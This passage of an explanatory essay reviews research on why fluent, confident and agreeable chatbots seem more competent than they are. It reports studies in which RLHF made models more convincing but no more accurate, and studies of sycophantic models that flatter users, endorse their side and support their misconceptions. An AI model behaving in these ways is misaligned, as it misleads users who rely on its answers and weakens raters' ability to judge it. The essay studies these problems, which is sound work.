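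Fluency, length and confidence don't always occur together. A landlord who is completely certain can write a long, clumsy letter, and a good doctor can say in one fluent sentence that she does not know what is causing a rash. The chatbot's reply about Ruth's bill was fluent and expressed no doubt.

### Lecturers who sound good

The best-known experiment on fluent speakers is the "Dr. Fox" lecture, which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published in 1973. According to Knight (1977) in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, they hypothesized that a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something even if the content was meaningless. They hired an actor to speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. He appeared as Dr. Myron L. Fox, a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann, according to Significance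 magazine.

Armstrong (1980) describes a one-hour lecture of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion. The 55 people who heard it over three sessions included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. On a questionnaire, they called the lecture clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

The 1973 Doctor Fox experiment had no comparison lecture, so it can't separate the effect of the actor's delivery from that of his grand introduction. The introduction may have helped him, as a famous brand name may help a chatbot. It is also unclear what the good ratings meant. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several groups of students and got the same favourable ratings every time. But when asked directly whether they had learned anything, the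 students did not think so, although they had enjoyed the talk.

A follow-up experiment summarised in Discover is more informative because it varied delivery and content separately. After watching a lecture, 207 students rated it and took a 26-question test. Students who saw lectures with more content did better on the test. They also rated those lectures higher when the delivery was dull, but when the lecturer was expressive, ratings were similar regardless of content. Expressive delivery also raised test scores, so the students were right to value it.

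Fluency also affects how much people think they have understood. In a 2013 experiment, Carpenter and three colleagues showed students a short video explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. The script was the same for everyone, but one group saw the lecturer speak smoothly with good eye contact, and the other saw the lecturer hunch over notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember much more, but they remembered about as much as the others. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues later reported the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues found that a fluent lecturer can sometimes improve learning too, in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (2020).

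A clear explanation of her bill could lead Ruth to make both mistakes, believing that the chatbot understands hospital billing and that she now understands it herself. The second belief would make her less likely to ask anyone else.

### Confident advisers and witnesses

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident, giving more extreme probabilities than the results justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they credited the adviser with more correct predictions. Price and Stone concluded that people use a "confidence heuristic",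 assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

Other experiments found that confidence can backfire when a witness makes a mistake (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007, *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*). Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the first, in which 48 students read one of four versions of a court transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty, and in half the versions was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief left. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony had no mistake, but less credible when it did. In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident, and they too turned against the confident witness after learning that both had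 made a mistake about something else that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain both sets of results by proposing that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a particular person's confidence matches the facts, and then use that evidence instead.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how confidence affects an adviser's credibility while controlling how much people could learn about the adviser's accuracy. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with advice from someone who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. In each group, some were always right in the first five rounds and others always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each of those rounds. On a five-point scale, participants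 rated confident advisers as more credible than less confident ones if the advisers had been accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but less credible if they had been inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

In the second study, with 377 people, some participants never found out how accurate their adviser was. They rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20), and the advisers' accuracy made no difference to these ratings. On average, they also moved their own estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure, compared with 60% for an unconfident one's.

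Another group could learn how accurate the adviser was by giving up a ticket in a lottery with a $100 prize. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought this information at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. People whose confident adviser was wrong needed the information most, but they were no more likely to buy it than people whose confident adviser was right. Ruth's situation is similar. To check her bill, she would have to make a phone call and wait on hold, and a chatbot that sounds sure gives her less reason to do so.

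Listeners may not punish overconfidence shown through manner, even after they see poor results. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had 444 people choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a quiz with a cash prize. Some participants read how well each candidate thought they had done in a practice round. Others watched videos of the candidates talking about where they came from, the confident one sprawling across the chairs and speaking boldly, the cautious one looking down and speaking softly. At first, just over two thirds of both groups chose the confident candidate. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of those who had read the candidates' self-assessments chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one.

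The researchers attribute this to "plausible deniability," meaning that a bold voice does not commit the speaker to any particular claim, so poor results do not clearly contradict it. In a later experiment, they tied the confident manner to a specific claim, and the advantage disappeared.

Chatbots often write in a confident tone without saying how likely the answer is to be right. If a chatbot confidently gives the wrong year for the Edict of Nantes, a user who discovers the mistake has a specific reason to distrust that tone. But a confident three-paragraph explanation of how hospitals set prices doesn't rest on a single claim, so its tone may still persuade the user after one detail turns out to be wrong.

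*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. It also finds that a forecaster whose confidence varies from one prediction to the next can seem more expert, even if their average confidence is lower. Judging forecasters this way is sensible, because someone who is equally sure of everything is probably not adjusting their confidence to what they know.

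### When a cue becomes cheap

Trusting a fluent and confident person is often reasonable. Wixted and Wells (2017) found that when police run an identification procedure properly, a witness's first identification is surprisingly accurate if the witness is highly confident, and error-prone if the witness has low confidence. In ordinary conversation, too, speaking fluently and in detail usually requires knowledge. Few people can talk for ten minutes about the law on residential leases, with examples and exceptions, unless they have studied it or worked with it. People who try without that background tend to slow down, repeat themselves or become vague.

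Suppose that 80% of people who are competent in a subject can give a fluent, detailed explanation of it, and that 20% of incompetent people can too. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A listener who starts with even odds that a speaker is competent should, after hearing such an explanation, move to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

Suppose that a language model that is competent in a subject produces a fluent, detailed explanation 98% of the time, and an incompetent one does so 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so seeing such an explanation raises a 50% estimate that the model is competent to only about 51%. These figures are assumptions, but the true ones might be similar. Every document in a model's training text shows how sentences fit together, so even a fairly weak model has trained on an enormous number of examples of fluent writing. A fact about one billing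 code may appear in only a handful of those documents, so a model can learn the style of a subject long before it learns the facts.

Under the same assumptions, a clumsy answer would tell the listener more than a fluent one. Only 2% of a competent model's answers would be clumsy, compared with 5% of an incompetent model's, so a clumsy answer would lower the probability that the model is competent from 50% to about 29%. But only about one answer in 30 would be clumsy, so the listener would seldom get this evidence.

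Changes in a person's fluency also help listeners judge what that person knows. A mechanic who explains the brakes smoothly but mumbles about the gearbox has shown the customer roughly where his knowledge runs out. The more often a chatbot sounds assured when it is right than when it is wrong, the more its tone helps a user decide whether to believe a particular answer. If it sounds equally assured in both cases, its tone can't help the user find the mistakes.

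### What models know and what readers think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's responses and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. These models are now far out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

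Before a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D. These probabilities are a form of confidence that users do not normally see. The researchers recorded them. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They could then compare the model's internal confidence with the confidence of people who had read only its text.

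In one study, participants' confidence in the models' answers matched the models' accuracy much less well than the models' internal confidence did, a difference called the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. With GPT-3.5, the average mismatch between people's confidence and the model's accuracy was about 29 percentage points, whether or not people thought they knew the topic well.

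The choice of questions may account for some of this. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, including many that were hard for the models, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions overall correctly. Someone used to a chatbot doing better would have overestimated the accuracy of these answers however they were written.

The study also found a discrimination gap, which is harder to explain this way. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who had read the explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information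 about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that opened by saying they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure of the answer. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. Its shortest version, typically nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted the answers much more when the model said it was sure. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the shortest version, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the "sure" and "not sure" wordings without regard to whether the model was right.

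Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the judgements from the second experiment where the two matched, such as those where people had read "I am not sure" and the model's internal confidence was low. Both gaps were considerably narrower in these cases than with the models' ordinary explanations. Nobody in the study used a chatbot that behaved this way throughout, but the result does show that people can make good use of expressions of doubt when they match the model's internal confidence.

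Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model but did not improve their own answers, because they didn't know enough to find the right one even when they had good reason to doubt the model. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants estimated whether the model was right and then gave their own answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Outside the laboratory, people can look things up, so a warning is more useful. If the chatbot had told Ruth it wasn't sure about the second charge, she could have called the billing office.

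Today's best models are right far more often than GPT-3.5, which may shrink the calibration gap without making people any better at judging answers. For example, a reader who is 90% confident in every answer is overconfident by 40 percentage points if the model is right half the time, but underconfident by 7 points if it is right 97% of the time. The reader is no better at telling which answers are wrong in the second case than in the first.

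### Convincing explanations of false claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, studied how wrong explanations affect people's own beliefs. They asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims written to be hard to judge were true. Some workers got no help, some ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some an explanation from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, which had been given the same paragraphs and judged about 78% of the claims correctly.

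Overall, the explanations seemed to work well. Workers who read them were right 74% of the time, about the same as the 73% for those who read Wikipedia, and they needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Workers with no help were right 59% of the time. The results look different when the claims are divided according to whether ChatGPT was right:

| What the worker saw | Worker's accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Worker's accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
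|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

People would have done better without help on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that nothing in the text made them suspicious. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

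In the same study, ChatGPT also argued both sides of each claim. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. In arguing that it was false, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. Readers can catch that mistake without knowing any astronomy, because 14 is more than 13. Seeing both arguments made people less likely to accept wrong explanations, but it did not make them more accurate overall than people who only read the Wikipedia paragraphs.

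### How training can reward convincing mistakes

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models sound surer in their explanations than their internal confidence warrants partly because they are trained on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possible reason is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

Training on ratings can reward persuasion without accuracy. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 75% with no gain in accuracy. If raters still approved only 30% of wrong answers, the model would have to be right 75% of the time to reach the same approval rate. Training guided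 only by ratings rewards both changes equally, and making wrong answers more persuasive may be easier.

The change also makes approval a weaker sign that an answer is right. Raters are three times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one before the change (90/30), but only one and a half times as likely after it (90/60).

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found this effect in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether answers the models gave before and after this training were correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Some of the programs passed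 the simple tests that a hurried judge would try but failed on other cases.

Those models were small by today's standards, and the judges had little time. Developers also now do much of their training on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and code, where persuasive writing doesn't improve the score of a wrong answer. But software can't check the answers to most of what people ask chatbots, such as whether a hospital bill is reasonable, so human impressions still matter for those questions.

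### What public votes measure

Public leaderboards provide evidence on a much larger scale. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

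Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores. A model that is 0.4 ahead of another should win about 60% of their contests.

A score calculated this way reflects everything that wins votes. In August 2024 the site's researchers introduced "style control", which adds terms to the formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The new scores estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect. Some small models, including GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the ranking after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

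So part of what had looked like competence was style. How large a part is unclear, because longer answers often contain more useful information, and the formula doesn't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for the extra information. The adjustment may therefore remove some credit that a model deserved. It also doesn't correct for mistakes that voters missed, since a wrong answer that wins a vote still counts in the model's favour.

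### Evidence that people see through padding

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that people are less easily impressed than these results suggest. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature at a time while keeping the content as similar as possible. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. To add jargon, for example, the model turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided.

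On average, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer that had more of these features (a correlation of −0.12). Reward models are programs trained to predict human ratings, so that developers don't need a person to rate every answer during training. For a strong reward model, the same correlation was +0.36. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

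Lists were an exception, since people preferred them nearly as much as the reward models did. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used a list, human raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model trained on such data can turn a mild human preference into a strong one, or reward a feature for its own sake when it merely tends to accompany good answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the padded or jargon-filled answer was marked as worse, which reduced the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Some of chatbots' bloated prose may therefore reflect the preferences of reward models more than those of the public.

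This is consistent with the finding that longer explanations raise people's confidence, because the two studies measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people which of two answers they preferred, and someone can find a long explanation tedious and still take it as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Their participants also saw both versions side by side, which makes padding easy to spot, whereas Ruth sees one answer at a time.

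The rewriting was also meant to keep the substance of each answer, so the study did not test whether people can resist a wrong answer that is brief, specific and well organised. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the explanations were short paragraphs that often quoted real sources, and most people believed them even when they were wrong.

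## Agreement as a sign of competence

People also judge an answer by whether it matches what they already believe. Suppose Ruth had instead opened the conversation with "I'm sure the hospital charged me twice," and the chatbot had replied that she was right and had a sharp eye for detail. She would probably have thought well of it, even though that answer would have been no easier for her to check than the one she actually got. Most of her evidence that the chatbot understood hospital billing would have been that it agreed with her.

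Agreement can affect how much people like a source, how much they trust it and how competent they think it is. These judgments can differ. Someone may like his brother-in-law but not take his advice on pensions, or think a surgeon is brilliant but doubt her explanation of her fees. Most studies of agreeable chatbots measure liking or trust, and only a few measure perceived competence.

### Experts who share one's views

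Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman (2011) tested whether people are more willing to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's conclusion fits their outlook. They surveyed 1,500 US adults, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*. Participants imagined that a friend who planned to read a book had asked whether its author seemed a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The author was fictional, with a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read an extract in which he described a risk as high, and others read one in which he described it as low. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns.

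When the author wrote that climate change was a serious risk, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. His credentials were the same for everyone. Still, these participants already had opinions about the climate, and it may be reasonable to think less of a scientist who seems to have reached the wrong conclusion in his own field.

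In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) removed that complication by having people judge a skill unrelated to their opinions. Participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and other shapes, and between shapes they said whether they agreed with political statements. After each response they saw the answer of one of four "sources", which were presented as earlier participants but were actually computer programs. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one source classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than guessing.

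The 97 people who could tell afterwards which sources shared their politics rated how good each one was at the shape task. They then sorted more shapes, choosing each time which of two sources to consult. The promise of a bonus for good performance gave them a reason to pick the more accurate one.

| Source | Rated competence at shapes (0 to 100) | Share of all choices | How often participants gave way when it disagreed |
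|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 75 | 33% | 62% |
| Like-minded, guessing | 69 | 30% | 57% |
| Politically opposed, 80% accurate | 63 | 24% | 58% |
| Politically opposed, guessing | 56 | 13% | 42% |

Participants gave some weight to accuracy, but they rated the like-minded guesser as more competent than the accurate source with opposing politics, and consulted the guesser more often. In a second experiment with 101 people, the like-minded guesser again received higher competence ratings (67 against 62). The difference in how often people consulted the two sources was smaller and could have been due to chance.

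Participants had good evidence about the sources' skill, because they saw each one classify 20 shapes and learned each time whether it was right. A score of 16 out of 20 is about 47 times as likely from a source that is 80% accurate as from one that is guessing. Marks and colleagues attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good opinion of someone in one area spreads to another. Their statistical analysis suggests that participants followed like-minded sources largely because they mistakenly believed those sources were better at the task, and not only because they liked them.

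The task was odd because the researchers had decided at random which shapes were blaps, so nobody could learn to recognise them. In each experiment, more than a third of the people who started failed the test of which sources shared their politics, and the researchers did not let them continue. The results therefore describe only people who had noticed the political agreement.

### When agreement is good evidence

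Agreement is sometimes a reasonable sign of competence. If a woman who has kept bees for thirty years hears a stranger say exactly what she would have said about a sick hive, she has good reason to think the stranger knows about bees.

A calculation shows how much depends on the judge's own knowledge. Suppose that a user has an opinion on a yes-or-no question and is right with probability *q*. A competent source is right 90% of the time, an incompetent one 50% of the time, and each reaches its answer independently of the user. A competent source agrees with the user when both are right or both are wrong:

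P(agrees, if competent) = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

An incompetent source agrees half the time, whatever *q* is, because it is only guessing. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio for agreement:

| How often the user is right (*q*) | Competent source agrees | Incompetent source agrees | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 66% | 50% | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
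| 0.3 | 34% | 50% | 0.68 |

Someone who gives a source a 50% chance of being competent should raise that to about 57% after it agrees with her, if she is usually right about that kind of question. If she is right only half the time, her estimate should stay at 50%. If she holds a common misconception and is right only 30% of the time, she should lower her estimate to about 40% when the source agrees with her and raise it when the source contradicts her.

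The value of *q* is how often the user is actually right, which may be very different from how sure she feels. A person who feels 90% sure of her opinions will treat agreement as having a ratio of 1.64, but if she is right half the time, the true ratio is 1. Novices are especially likely to make this mistake, because they need help with the questions on which their own opinions are least reliable.

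Many participants in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues may have applied this rule correctly to opinions they were too sure of. People who were certain that climate change was a serious risk had a reason to give a lower rating to a scientist who disagreed, and so did people who were certain that it wasn't, though the two groups could not both have been right.

That defence doesn't work for the shape task, where agreement about politics was no evidence of skill. Nor does it work once people know the right answer. Giving some credit for agreement can be reasonable while the outcome is unknown, but afterwards a correct prediction deserves the same credit whether or not the observer agreed with it. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people predicted the value of financial assets, saw someone else's prediction and then learned the outcome. Participants gave the other person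 considerable credit for correct predictions they had agreed with, but hardly any for those they had disagreed with.

### Sources that agree by default

The calculation assumes that the source reaches its answer independently, but the user's opinion is usually already in the conversation when a chatbot answers. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the merits.

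Suppose a source automatically agrees with the user 80% of the time and answers independently the other 20%. If the user is right 70% of the time, a competent source agrees with her 93.2% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.66) and an incompetent one 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). The likelihood ratio falls from 1.32 to about 1.04, so agreement should raise a 50% estimate of the source's competence to only 51%.

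Agreement also becomes weaker evidence about the question itself. Agreement from a competent, independent source raises the probability that this user is right from 70% to about 95%, but agreement from a competent source with the 80% habit raises it to only about 74%.

When a source that habitually agrees with the user does disagree, its disagreement is as informative as an independent source's. The competent source with this habit disagrees 6.8% of the time and the incompetent one 10% of the time, a ratio of 0.68, the same as for independent sources. If a chatbot that nearly always agrees with Ruth tells her that she has misread her bill, she should take that as seriously as she would from an independent source of equal competence.

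A long run of agreement should make a user suspicious. If she is right about 70% of questions of some kind, even a competent source should contradict her about a third of the time. Ten agreements in a row are roughly 30 times as likely from a competent source that agrees by default 80% of the time as from one that answers independently. A user who overlooks default agreement will take the same ten agreements as strong evidence of competence. If each agreement is 1.32 times as likely from a competent source as from an incompetent one, ten in a row are about 16 times as likely.

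Measured rates of agreement vary widely with the type of question. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on three sets of two-answer questions, mostly about opinions. An even-handed model would match the user's stated view about 50% of the time. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini matched it between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time. A model that would otherwise match the user half the time could reach 71.7% by agreeing automatically in about 43% of cases. For a user who is right 70% of the time, this would make the likelihood ratio about 1.13.

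The same model yielded less often on questions of fact. Even when instructed to be as agreeable as possible, it abandoned a right answer less than 10% of the time after a user suggested a wrong one. Older systems seem to have yielded much more often. In a 2025 study that Batista and Griffiths cite, models from seven families accepted a user's wrong answer about 64% of the time on average after the user wrote a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X".

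### Growing surer without learning anything

An agreeable chatbot can also change the user's perception of *q* by making her more confident in her own opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence she sees.

They imagine a person who has seen some initial evidence, *d*₀, and considers several hypotheses with different probabilities. She picks one and tells the chatbot, which replies with a new piece of evidence, *d*₁. She then updates the probability of each hypothesis *h* using Bayes' theorem:

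p(*h*, given *d*₀ and *d*₁) ∝ p(*d*₁, given *h*) × p(*h*, given *d*₀)

If a chatbot draws its evidence from the world without regard to a user's guess, repeatedly updating on that evidence will lead her towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives her evidence she would expect to see if her guess were true. She doesn't know this, so she counts the evidence as independent support for her guess.

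Suppose 100 people have a cough, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the cause is an allergy and a 40% chance that it is a cold. Sixty of them ask a chatbot about allergies, forty ask about colds, and each hears facts that support the cause they asked about. After a long enough conversation, each person is almost certain of that cause. But the average probability they give to an allergy is still about 60%, so the group has learned nothing about what causes such coughs. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general if people pick hypotheses in proportion to how probable they think each one is.

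The chatbot in this example does not need to say anything false. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket*, which discusses a related mathematical model, notes that a sycophantic selection of facts can distort beliefs as badly as falsehoods.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it with help from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct. Many people first guess that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot can reinforce that guess by offering 8, 10, 12, or show that it is too narrow by offering 2, 8, 14, since both sequences fit the real rule.

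With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. When the researchers instructed it to confirm people's guesses, the results were similar, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points. When it took even-number sequences from a random list regardless of the guesses, 29.5% found the rule, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people dropped out of this last group before giving a final rating, which makes the confidence comparison imperfect, but the difference is very large.

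The task was abstract, lasted about five minutes and had nothing at stake. It also measured people's confidence in their own ideas, not their opinion of the chatbot. The likelihood ratios suggest how that confidence could affect their opinion. A user whose confidence rises from 70% to 90% will treat the chatbot's next agreement as evidence of competence with a ratio of 1.64 instead of 1.32, even though she is no more likely to be right.

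### How people rate chatbots that take their side

The largest body of evidence on how people rate sycophantic chatbots comes from conversations about personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models took the writer's side in 51% of the cases where readers had decided the writer was wrong.

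In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and preferred it. A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes two of the experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. They also rated it 8% higher on "performance trust", a measure of how capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous the model seems. This is the study's closest measure of judged competence, and the difference was about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7.

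In that experiment, Cheng and colleagues had instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may have been marking down a chatbot that condemned them more than rewarding one that agreed. The other experiment had a fairer comparison, because participants read either GPT-4o's defence of someone's behaviour or a reply that gave Reddit readers' verdict. The sycophantic reply still received 6% more performance trust, though these participants were imagining themselves in someone else's dispute.

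Participants did not seem to recognise one-sidedness when it favoured them. In their written comments, some called the sycophantic model objective, fair or unbiased, and such remarks were about as common for the critical model.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) similarly found that brief conversations about politics with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. People also rated the agreeable responses as higher in quality. Batista and Griffiths report that these participants came away with a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. Ratings of quality may reflect enjoyment as well as perceived competence, particularly when the conversation has just made the rater feel clever.

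### When there is a right answer

Disputes and political arguments have no agreed correct answers, so these experiments can't show whether people overrate a chatbot that is doing its job badly. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task with measurable results. It gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, with a different chatbot to help with each. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts.

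Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received information about any misconception in the student's question. By default, the model tended to correct the misconception, but the researchers instructed the sycophantic version to support it. The two performed about equally well on questions without misconceptions.

The researchers scored each repaired program on new data, counting the original program as 0% and a fully repaired one as 100%. Students improved their programs by 49.3% on average with the corrective chatbot, but by only 4.8% with the sycophantic one. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program did not have, and received code to solve it. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more turns trying to make the code run.

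Yet the students didn't rate either chatbot as significantly more helpful, reliable or enjoyable than the other. Only seven of the 24 described a difference related to agreement, and half noticed no difference. Some blamed themselves, thinking they had asked the sycophantic chatbot worse questions. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. The students were also partly aware of what had happened, because they thought that their programs had improved more with the corrective chatbot and that it had offered more alternative ideas.

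Another student wrongly believed that the program was not overfitting (learning quirks of its training examples that don't apply to new ones). The corrective chatbot said that it was, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot low for reliability, explaining that it had said overfitting was the problem when it might not be. In terms of the earlier calculation, this student had a low *q* and treated disagreement as a sign of incompetence.

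### Accurate under pressure, but less popular

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the baseline version had no special instructions. Of the other two, one was told to be mildly sycophantic and the other strongly sycophantic. All four answered between 53% and 54% of neutral exam questions correctly, so the instructions had not affected the model's knowledge.

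When a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer, the objective version still gave the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Someone who tested these models by arguing with them would see very different performances, even though the models have the same underlying knowledge.

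The researchers then had 200 people each talk to one of the four versions about questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People liked and trusted the objective version least, though it had been the best at keeping to right answers. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26.

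The participants who gave the ratings were discussing matters of opinion and never saw the factual tests, so these figures don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and the study could not separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. Naveed and Fain did not ask participants how competent the model was, but they found that the objective version left people less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline.

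Developers who train models on human ratings can end up rewarding agreement without intending to. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters comparing two answers tended to favour the one that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, the company blamed a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the signal that had limited sycophancy.

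### Where flattery stops working

Making an AI more agreeable does not always improve how people rate it. In Naveed and Fain's study, the baseline was already quite agreeable, and neither sycophantic version received significantly higher ratings for respect, satisfaction or trust.

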